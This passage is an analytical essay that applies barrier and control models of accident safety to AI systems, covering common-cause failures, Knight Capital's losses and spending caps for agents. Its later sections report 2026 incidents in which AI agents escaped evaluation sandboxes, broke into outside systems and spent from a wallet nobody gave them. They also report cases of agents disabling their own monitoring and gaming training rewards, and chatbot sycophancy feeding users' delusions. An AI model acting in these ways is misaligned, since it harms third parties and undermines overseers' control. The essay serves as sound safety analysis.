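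As with the factory that stored poison beside a stream, a stronger wall only makes a large release less likely, while a smaller inventory limits how much can escape. Hollnagel avoids part of this confusion by separating the elimination of hazards from prevention and protection, which both use barriers. Reducing the inventory is closer to elimination, although what remains can still kill someone.

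The size of the hazard also affects how well the barriers work. A physical barrier can withstand only so much force. Sklet reproduces a list of requirements for barriers that goes back to R. J. Taylor in 1988, including that changes to the plant must not exceed a barrier's capacity. If a company doubles the flammable gas it stores, its existing blast wall may no longer be strong enough. Johnson made a point of looking for such changes, on the principle that trouble in a stable system means something has changed. Conversely, reducing the gas makes the wall more likely to survive an explosion.

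### Three barriers and one cause

When a hazard has to stay large, people usually put several barriers in a row, which nuclear engineers call defence in depth. Suppose workers are pumping fuel into a storage tank. Three barriers guard against an overflow: an operator who watches the level on a display, an alarm in the supervisor's office, and an automatic shut-off. Each fails one time in ten when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

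Suppose the display, the alarm and the shut-off all take their reading from the same gauge, and a wrong reading accounts for a tenth of each barrier's failures. A wrong reading can then defeat all three barriers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

1. The gauge defeats all three barriers with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or once in 100.
2. Each barrier also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.09. All three do so together with probability 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007.
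3. Adding the two gives about 0.0107, or once in 93.

Each barrier is as reliable as before, but an overflow is now more than ten times as likely. In general, if each of *n* barriers fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures share one cause, the chance that all fail is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding barriers shrinks only the second term. A fourth barrier on the same gauge would reduce the chance of an overflow from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99, whereas four independent barriers would all fail together 1 time in 10,000. Halving the share of failures that come from the gauge would help more than adding that fourth barrier, reducing the chance to about 1 in 171 with only three barriers.

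The fractions here are invented, and in a real plant people may not know how many failures share a cause. Even a small share greatly raises the chance that all three barriers fail, because that chance would otherwise be the product of three small numbers. Taylor therefore requires that no single cause affect two barriers. Some industry standards make independence part of the definition of a protection layer, but Sklet's definition of a barrier does not. A company that follows his definition can correctly count three barriers in the fuel depot and still be wrong to multiply their failure rates.

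A single decision can also cause several barriers to fail, such as a cut in the maintenance budget that leaves the alarm and the shut-off both neglected. A limit on the amount of fuel does not have this weakness. If the fuel comes from a lorry that holds 5,000 litres, at most 5,000 litres can spill, even if every barrier fails.

### Safety as barriers or as control

Hollnagel accepts that barriers are necessary, but he argues that they are basically reactive and so cannot guarantee safety by themselves. His objection is sound as a warning against relying on barriers alone. Companies often install barriers long before any accident, and a wall round a fuel tank holds a spill whatever caused it, but someone still has to foresee that fuel might spill. Sklet says that a barrier should be related to a specific hazard, so nobody can be sure of having all the barriers they need without knowing all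 the hazards.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a different starting point. Her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a problem of control. Its three basic parts are easiest to see in the fuel depot.

- A safety constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as that the fuel never rises above the top of the tank.
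- The hierarchical control structure is everyone and everything that enforces the constraint. The shut-off controls the pump, managers direct the operators, and a regulator oversees the managers. Instructions pass down, and information about what is happening has to come back up.
- A process model is a controller's picture of the state of the plant, whether that controller is a person or a computer.

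Suppose the depot's gauge calculates the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank and is calibrated for diesel. A manager decides to store petrol there instead, which is more than a tenth lighter, and nobody adjusts the gauge. When the tank is full, the gauge shows it as less than nine tenths full, so neither the operator nor the shut-off stops the pump, and the tank overflows. No part has broken, and everyone has responded correctly to the information they had. An investigator looking for a faulty component would find none, while one using STAMP would ask why the process model was wrong and why whoever looked after the gauge was never told of the change.

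This is an advantage, and Leveson could have claimed it without attacking Reason. Instead, she dismisses his Swiss cheese model as a new version of the domino theory that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich drew an accident as a row of five dominoes, running from a worker's ancestry and social environment to the injury. When the first domino falls, it brings down the rest. According to Hopkins, Leveson claims that Reason's model likewise assumes a chain of failures with a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors and overlooks causes from years earlier.

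Hopkins, a sociologist writing for a volume in Reason's honour, rejects all these claims. His main reply distinguishes two meanings of "cause". A falling domino is a sufficient cause because it is enough to knock over the next one. A failed barrier is only a necessary cause, because the accident would not have happened without it but the next barrier normally holds. He adds that Reason traces operators' errors back to the organisation, and that latent conditions are causes that may be years old. Larouzee and Le Coze also point out that Leveson treats the operator's unsafe act as the final event in the model, when the final event is the accident. Reason's defenders have the stronger argument on all these points.

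They do less well on independence. Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, objects that the model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this "is not the fault of the model". He is right about Reason's fuller diagram, in which one bad management decision can open holes in several defences. But the popular picture shows only separate slices with scattered holes, which encourages people to multiply the failure rates and get 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 93.

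Many people who use the picture do not read it as Reason intended. Larouzee and Le Coze describe Thomas Perneger's survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and few thought that adding a barrier would make the system safer. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that a simple picture shared by different professions is valuable even if they interpret it differently. Such a picture is a poor basis for estimating how often a tank will overflow, though it may be valuable in a meeting about safety culture.

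The dispute also involves suspicions about motive. Hopkins thinks that ambitious theorists attack great ones to make their names, and Larouzee and Le Coze point out that consultants sell safety models. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy, so the commercial motive applies to both sides, but motives have no bearing on whether barriers fail independently.

Hopkins's distinction between causes shows that the Swiss cheese model is useful for investigating past accidents. To work out what would have stopped the last accident, an investigator needs only its necessary causes, and can find them without being able to predict anything. Estimating how likely the next accident is requires knowing how the barriers fail together, which the model does not provide.

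Yang and Haugen combine barriers and control. They use STAMP to find how a barrier function can fail, including through wrong process models and missing information. At the fuel depot, this analysis could lead the engineers to connect the shut-off to a separate float switch, which would still work if the gauge read too low.

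## Harm that is not done by energy

At the fuel depot, the gauge gave a wrong reading, but the spilled petrol did the damage. Wrong information can also do harm when nothing spills, burns or moves. Leveson raised this objection to the energy model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), which presents her control-based account of safety. She wrote that the most common accident models assume an accident is an uncontrolled release of energy or an interference with its normal flow. But as people depend more on information systems, lost or incorrect information can cause physical, scientific or financial losses.

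Sixteen years later, Leveson (2020) seemed to defend the assumption she had criticised. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, a column for computing professionals, she pointed out that software cannot catch fire or explode. Only physical things can damage life and property, and they usually need energy to do it. Software releases only bits, which may become a signal to something that releases energy. She gave the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the rocket exploded.

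The two positions are compatible because the column is about software that controls machines, while the earlier paper also covers losses that involve no dangerous machine. The column's claim is too broad only if "property" includes money in a bank account, which a thief can take without damaging anything physical.

### Three routes to harm

Information can lead to harm through a command to a machine, an action in a digital or financial system, or a message that changes what a person believes or can do.

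When a command to a machine leads to harm, energy still does the damage. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. Leveson recounts that "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and that the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The energy in the crash came from the aircraft's motion.

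A designer can cap that energy if the machine needs little of it to do its job. Airliner designers don't have this option, because an airliner has to fly fast to stay up. If the motor and gears impose the limit on the hospital's linen cart, a collision delivers at most 280 joules even when an AI agent steers the cart into a visitor. If the limit exists only in software that the agent can change, a wrong command could remove it.

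An action in a digital or financial system can make someone lose money, data or access. If an account holds £500 and the bank allows no credit, no thief, typing error or AI agent can remove more than £500, so the balance limits the loss much as the amount of water behind a dam limits the flood. Deleting a database can destroy no more than the records in it. The loss from stolen access is harder to bound, because someone who gets into an email account may be able to reset the passwords to a dozen others. The possible loss then depends on everything that account can be used to open.

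The harm from a message usually depends on what the reader does next. False medical advice may persuade a patient to stop taking a drug, and a recipe for poison may enable someone to make it. A chemical or a lack of treatment then does the physical damage, but nobody can calculate from the message how the reader will act. Some messages also cause distress without the reader doing anything.

The routes can combine, as when a forged invoice persuades a clerk to make a payment. If the clerk can pay out at most £1,000, that limit holds whether a criminal wrote the invoice, an AI model wrote it, or a supplier sent it by mistake. A limit on the last step applies regardless of what led to it, so a limit on money or energy is worth looking for even when the event begins with persuasion.

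### Why a short message can do great harm

Information acts as a trigger when it releases energy, money or human effort stored somewhere else. The size of the message then does not indicate the size of the harm. A payment order for £100,000 is three digits longer than one for £100, and a one-sentence bomb threat can empty a hospital and occupy a town's police. The limit has to apply to the stored energy, money or effort, just as it has to apply to the leaked gas rather than the spark.

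Restricting which messages a system can send is more useful than restricting their length. If a controller can send a valve only "open" or "close", an engineer can work out which command is worse in each state of the plant. The engineer still needs to know how much water is behind the valve, because limiting the controller to two commands does not prevent a flood if one of those commands can cause it.

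Energy has four properties that make it easier to limit than information. It is conserved, so a blow cannot deliver more energy than its sources held, whereas anyone can copy a message and keep the original. Heat and blast weaken as they spread, so distance protects people, but a digital copy reaches another continent intact. Energy also stops being dangerous once it is spent, so a bullet that has stopped cannot hurt anyone else, while a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. Researchers have measured roughly how much force a body can withstand, but nobody has a comparable figure for false or cruel sentences.

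### Haddon's reply, tested on a leak and a rumour

The best reply to Leveson's objection is Haddon's 1980 version of the ten strategies. He wrote that they covered damage to "systems" as well as structures, and "not just from necessary and specific agents". In this sense, a leaked file or a false rumour can be a hazard, even though neither causes harm through energy.

The extension has a drawback, however, because a hazard without a necessary agent may have no quantity to limit. In that case, the first premise of the argument for a consequence bound does not hold.

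Consider a clinic that holds the files of 10,000 patients. Every strategy has a plausible use against a leak:

- **Before a leak:** the clinic can decline to record details it does not need, delete old files, lock the system, or let staff open only a few files an hour.
- **Between the files and a thief:** it can keep the archive on a computer with no outside connection, encrypt the files, or replace patients' names with codes.
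- **After a leak:** laws against dismissing people for illness make patients less vulnerable, and the clinic can get published files taken down and compensate the people affected.

The list can still be used to limit how many people a leak exposes. If the clinic keeps only 1,000 files, each about one patient, a leak exposes at most 1,000 patients, however it begins. The harm to each person is not limited in this way, since one leaked diagnosis may lead to someone losing a job while another has no effect. The files may also identify relatives, so the clinic has to count them too.

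Haddon's strategies still suggest useful measures against a false rumour that a town's water is poisoned, such as preparing people to doubt rumours, slowing the forwarding of messages, and publishing test results. But it is unclear what reducing the amount would mean. If everyone who hears the rumour tells two new people, the number of new hearers doubles with each round, so halving the number who hear it at the start delays its spread by only one round. The list can therefore serve as a checklist for this rumour, but it gives no upper limit on the harm.

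Used as a checklist, Haddon's strategies can still prevent a great deal of harm when the hazard has no fixed limit. Germs multiply as rumours do, yet vaccination controls disease. The lack of a limit matters when someone wants to promise that the worst case will be small.

Any such promise also depends on which losses people count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, notes that Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety drew attention to losses the industry had dismissed, including harm to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which occupants hit the inside of the car. A clinic that counts only exposed patients could similarly overlook people who stop seeking treatment because they no longer trust it.

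### Is an AI model an agent, a vehicle or a vector?

Calling an AI model the injury agent repeats Gordon's mistake about the loose board. An agent is something without which a particular kind of harm cannot occur, but fraud, poisoning and dangerous advice are all much older than AI. Even delusions about machines are old. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1919 on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them.

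"Vehicle" is the closest of Haddon's terms for a chatbot that passes on a harmful message, as contaminated milk passes on germs. The comparison is imperfect because a model can write a different message for each reader. A "vector" is a living carrier, such as a mosquito that moves between villagers, but the term is also a useful comparison for an AI agent that contacts person after person without anybody directing each contact.

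None of the three terms fits a model that steers a machine such as a cart, because the cart is the vehicle of the mechanical energy and the model only triggers its release. The choice of term affects which controls people consider.

| If one treats the model as | One would mainly control | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The injury agent | Whether the model exists | The same harm by other means |
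| A vehicle | What it carries, and to whom | New content that it produces |
| A vector | Its numbers, movement and contacts | Harm from a single contact |
| A trigger | The energy or money it can release | Harm that needs no such store |

For payments and commands to machines, "trigger" is the most useful description because it points a designer to the store that determines the size of the loss. For messages, "vehicle" is better, but it doesn't identify the injury agent.

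### Psychological harm

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose that safety engineers assess psychological harm from AI alongside physical harm. They would leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, because these are often too indirect and slow for existing methods to assess. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which deliberately includes passing frustration as well as mental illness, and leave the acceptable level to be decided in a risk assessment.

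This low threshold defines what counts as harm, but it does not show how much exposure a person can take unharmed, as an injury threshold would. The difference matters for the controls that Fearnley and colleagues suggest. They sketch a bow-tie diagram, which places an unwanted event between its causes and its consequences and shows the controls on each side. For abusive output from a chatbot, one control on the consequences is a limit on the rate of interaction. That limit would cap the harm only if the harm depended on the amount of interaction, but a single hateful reply might cause serious distress.

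Reports from chatbot users and people close to them suggest that long exposure can contribute to harm, but do not establish what dose is harmful. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of these. Four accounts described a suicide. The median duration of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that reported it. Under Haddon's 48-hour convention, harm that took so long to appear would be classed as a disease rather than an injury.

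The people in this study chose to report harm, nobody could verify their diagnoses, and the study had no comparison group of users who remained well. Morrin and colleagues therefore say that the accounts cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. For the same reasons, nobody can use the accounts to work out how long a person can safely use a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 chatbot conversation messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Attachment might prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in long conversations might become attached. If attachment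 does prolong them, exposure grows as the harm develops. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that clinical work has suggested feedback loops of this kind. A car crash has no such loop, because the driver's injury does not increase the car's speed.

Counting messages would also be a poor way to measure the dose, because a few exchanges could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. In all those logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed only 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth of these cases.

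False statements may not be necessary for the harm, which is a reason to doubt that falsehood is the injury agent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who revise their beliefs perfectly rationally while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made spirals into false belief less common but did not end them, because a chatbot that states only truths can still select the ones that support what the user already thinks. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from patients.

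*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a randomised study, comes nearest to measuring a dose. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make the AI seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They varied the vector's strength with a multiplier, plotted people's preferences against the multiplier, and took measurements over 20 daily sessions. Researchers can therefore vary one feature of a conversation by degrees and measure a response. But the multiplier is specific to a particular model and, unlike the joule, does not carry over to other sources. Preferring an AI that seeks a relationship is also not an injury, so a designer cannot use the curve to find which setting would keep a vulnerable user from harm.

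## Limiting what AI systems can do

An AI agent's authority is what it is permitted and technically able to do, such as spend money, write files or send messages. An agent may be able to do things it is not permitted to do. For example, an employer may tell an agent not to use the internet but leave its computer connected, so the instruction works only if the agent follows it. A bound on the consequences of an agent's actions therefore has to be based on what the agent is able to do.

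### Machines

Of the three routes to harm, commands to machines are the easiest to limit, because energy still does the damage. Sadowski (2025) points out in *You vs. the Robot Factory* that an industrial robot presents the same collision hazard after a trained algorithm replaces its fixed program, although collisions may become more or less likely and may need different controls.

A speed limit therefore works for an AI-driven forklift as it does for any other. A loaded forklift of 4,000 kg has about 5.6 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 6 km/h and about 62 at 20 km/h. Gears that hold it to the lower speed do limit its energy, but 5.6 kilojoules is still twenty times the energy of the hospital's linen cart. Like the cart, the forklift also needs a limit on force.

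A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's control system keeps it from crossing. It limits who the vehicle can hit, but not how hard. The designer also has to allow for stopping distance. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it loses power 50 metres up, it travels nearly 48 metres forward before it hits the ground (ignoring air resistance), so a fence that allows only for braking doesn't cover a loss of power, as it should.

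How well a limit works also depends on where it is placed. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment, including robotic arms. According to MarkTechPost's *Anthropic Opens a Research Preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS)*, the standard's safety limits are in the driver, the software that passes commands to the device, rather than in the prompt that instructs the model. A limit in the driver is safer than an instruction in the prompt, but unlike a limit in the gears, it fails if the agent can rewrite the driver.

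### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Like energy, money can be measured, and US regulators already require stockbrokers to limit it before their automated systems act. The best-known failure of such limits, at Knight Capital in 2012, did not involve AI. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the order was complete. In July, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that no longer kept count of the shares already traded. On 1 August, that server kept sending orders after the customers had received their shares.

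In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders to Knight Capital led to more than 4 million trades, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million. It accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

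Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted trades collected, but the limit was not connected to the router. The trades came to more than 3,000 times the limit, and at a steady pace they would have passed it in less than a second. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

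The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the whole firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders of the wrong price or size. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

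A working limit would have saved Knight most of its loss. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of unwanted positions, so at that rate a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000. A limit on positions does not strictly cap the loss, though. Shares that a firm has bought can lose no more than their price, but if it has sold shares it does not own, it has to buy them back later, and the price could rise to any level. The limit also has to count orders still waiting to trade. Knight's limits for its trading groups left these out, so a group could have stayed within its limit while sending far too many orders.

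The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether it could stop erroneous orders "regardless of the specific system that sent the orders". A threshold on the whole firm's orders applies whether the errors come from a missed server, test data or an AI agent that has misread its instructions. However, the rule lets each firm choose its own threshold, and one set too high gives little protection.

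### An agent with $1,000 a day

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a business. Its bank refuses any payment that would take its spending above $1,000 in any 24 hours, and someone cuts the agent off within 72 hours after it goes wrong. Because 72 hours contain three 24-hour periods, the agent can spend at most $3,000 in that time. In general, if the agent can spend up to *A* in any period of length *w* and is cut off within time *T*, the most it can spend is A × T/w, with T/w rounded up to a whole number.

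The most an agent can spend depends on how the limit is worded. If the $1,000 allowance instead resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11 p.m. on Monday can spend $4,000 by 11 p.m. on Thursday, because that period includes parts of four calendar days.

A hundred such agents could spend $300,000 if they all went wrong in the same three days. If they run on the same model with the same instructions, one flaw could affect them all, which is a common-cause failure. The business could instead set a limit for all the agents together, as the market access rule requires for a firm's orders. A shared allowance of $10,000 a day would limit the three-day total to $30,000, however many agents there were.

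The 72-hour figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on someone noticing. If nobody notices for 83 days, one agent can spend $83,000 and a hundred can spend $8.3 million. A prepaid balance of $3,000 that only a person can top up keeps spending within the original cap even if nobody notices. Permission that lapses every 72 hours has a similar effect, unless the person in charge renews it out of habit.

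The bank's limit also applies only to the bank account. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Fortune, describes a test in June 2026 in which an OpenAI model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet. The model had found the wallet without being given it by the testers, and OpenAI identified the payment only in September. A limit on the testers' own account would not have prevented the payment. The second premise of the bounding argument failed because the model could also spend money from outside the limit.

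Even a perfect spending limit does not cap the harm an agent can do. The agent might sign a contract that leaves the business in debt, or spend $20 on something that does far more than $20 of damage. The limit also does not cap the messages and code the agent sends, because sending them costs almost nothing. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a model published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it. That number depended on who happened to install the package, not on how much the model could spend.

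### No authority, or less of it

The table groups Haddon's ten strategies by what they would mean for an AI agent.

| Measure | Haddon's strategies | What it limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant no authority | 1 | The agent's power to act, held at zero | A cap of zero on direct harm |
| Grant less authority | 2 and 7 | The money, records or energy within reach, or the kinds of action | A cap, if the agent cannot get more |
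| Slow it | 4 | Actions per hour | A cap only if something also ends the activity |
| Separate it | 3, 5 and 6 | Routes to other systems | A reduction, since a route that opens may allow full harm |
| Make the target sturdier | 8 | The share of attempts that succeed | A reduction |
| Detect and undo | 9 and 10 | How long the harm goes on, and how much of it lasts | A reduction |

Granting no authority can mean not using AI for the task. Sadowski gives the example of a camera system that recognises people and shuts off dangerous machinery when someone enters a restricted area. A door switch that shuts off the machinery might be safer. Granting no authority can also mean letting an agent draft payments that only a clerk can send. The drafts can still mislead the clerk, and a clerk who approves hundreds of them a day may stop reading them.

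Granting less access is usually more practical. A business can give an agent a copy of its customer database to edit and withhold the original until a person has checked the changes. This is Haddon's seventh strategy, because the agent can make as many mistakes as before but they do less harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the systems that store its models. This leaves fewer accounts for an agent or a thief to misuse, although each remaining account still gives the same access as before.

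Authority over information is hard to measure, and permission to look something up can give an agent more power than it seems to. To read a web page, an agent has to send the site a request, which a badly protected site may treat as a command. "Read-only" access to the internet therefore does not cap what an agent can do to the computers it reads from.

### Slowing an agent down

Limiting how fast an AI system can act gives people more time to intervene. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. With a limit of ten new addresses an hour, the scan would have taken more than five weeks. But if nobody intervenes, the limit only delays the harm, just as a narrow outlet on a tank of acid only delays the loss of the acid.

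Slowing a system down helps most when harm builds up over many small actions, as at Knight. It is much less useful when one action can do serious damage, such as deleting a database or publishing a stolen file. A designer could require an hour's delay before any deletion takes effect, but the delay only helps if someone checks the deletion during that hour.

### Isolation in the evaluations of 2026

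Companies that test dangerous abilities in AI models have relied mainly on separation. They run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no uncontrolled connection to the outside. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the sandbox was supposed to prevent harm.

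OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got past the sandbox's controls, reached the internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. The sandbox was never completely sealed, because agents needed to install software through an internal service, and that service had a flaw nobody knew about.

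OpenAI had earlier warnings. By late May agents had used the same service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity evaluations, and they advised that it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Like Knight's response to its test-data loss, the repair dealt with a known cause but left the size of the possible harm unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

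OpenAI points out that its public products have more safeguards. It repeated the evaluation with the instructions and tools used in ChatGPT and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But a company that runs an evaluation many thousands of times could still see a few breaches, and a breach can be just as harmful when it is rare. The number of such events is in dispute. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state is suing OpenAI and alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. No court has yet established that claim.

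The separation failed in a simpler way at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open without either company knowing. The models did not have to break out of anything, and for much of the time they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

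Anthropic at first described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August it also blamed the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning, and it later said that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Physically disconnecting the sandbox from the internet would have kept the models away from those organisations, whether the models were reckless or merely misinformed.

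In the August post, Anthropic admits that it relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to block internet access by default, confirm before each evaluation that it is blocked, and tell the model what it may not do rather than what it supposedly cannot do. It has also built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and suspicious, to block escape attempts before they take effect. Knight's monitoring had no such way to block actions beforehand. But a classifier has to detect an escape attempt and may miss a new kind, whereas a spending limit only has to add up payments.

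Isolation also offers no protection when the task needs a connection. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access.

### Sturdier targets

In Anthropic's three incidents, the models used basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords, so ordinary precautions might have stopped them. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which are much harder to guard against.

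Hardening one target protects that target, but an agent that can use any way in can move on to the next. Suppose it tries 9,000 organisations, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being open to it. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If every organisation cut its own chance of being open a hundredfold, the chance that at least one is open would still be about 9%. That would be a great improvement, but it would require all 9,000 to act, and it would not reduce the harm to an organisation the agent did enter.

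Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the country's organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible because criminals may use similar agents on purpose. It also shifts some of the work to organisations that had no say in the test. They can limit the harm more reliably by storing less data, as the clinic can with its patient files.

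### How long it took to notice

Australia had a particular reason to be interested, because on 19 June Australian time an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, shows how slowly people responded.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
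|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

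OpenAI sent the email 29 days after its security team recorded the breach. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough."

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the portal's data as "non-sensitive", so the harm was probably small because the agent could reach little of value. The response was too slow to explain it, since 83 days passed before anyone warned the government. The delay would have been the same if the portal had held patients' files.

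Anthropic was no quicker to find its incidents. The earliest dates from April, but the company began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data.

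Detection has since improved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That would be fast enough for the agent limited to $1,000 a day, but Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Agents can also weaken their own monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October in which this happened during routine work.

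### What people can undo

In February 2026, after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards, Anthropic rolled back three days of training to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks. This worked because the company had kept the copy and the damage was still inside its own systems. OpenAI similarly deleted the administrator accounts that agents had created in its systems and started rebuilding the computers the agents had compromised.

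Recovery is harder once data or software has left a system. Replacing a stolen password, as Hugging Face had done with two before OpenAI contacted it, makes the old one useless but does not retrieve what a thief has already copied. Financiarul describes an agent that downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation and kept its access even after its changes there were reversed. The public site that hosted the malicious package from Anthropic's test removed it, but some systems had already run it. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a milder problem that OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents leave posts on other people's websites and someone then has to clean them up.

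Trying to undo an error can also make it worse. While Knight's faulty server was still sending orders, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers reverted to the old function and began to malfunction in the same way. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders even if no one knew which server was at fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

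## Limiting harm from what AI systems say and make

Disconnecting an AI agent stops its actions but does not affect people who have already read its messages or saved its pictures. A set of instructions may help someone make a weapon, a chatbot may talk a voter into a false belief, and a fake nude may humiliate the person it appears to show. These harms happen after the content has left the system, so limiting what the agent can spend or connect to does not prevent them. Haddon's strategies suggest other places to act. A developer can control what a model learns and who may use it, a messaging service can slow the spread of its output, and the people who receive that output can become harder to harm.

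### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If the developer filters out text about dangerous viruses, the model may never learn how to make one. This is Haddon's first strategy if the filter catches everything relevant, and his second if some of it gets through.

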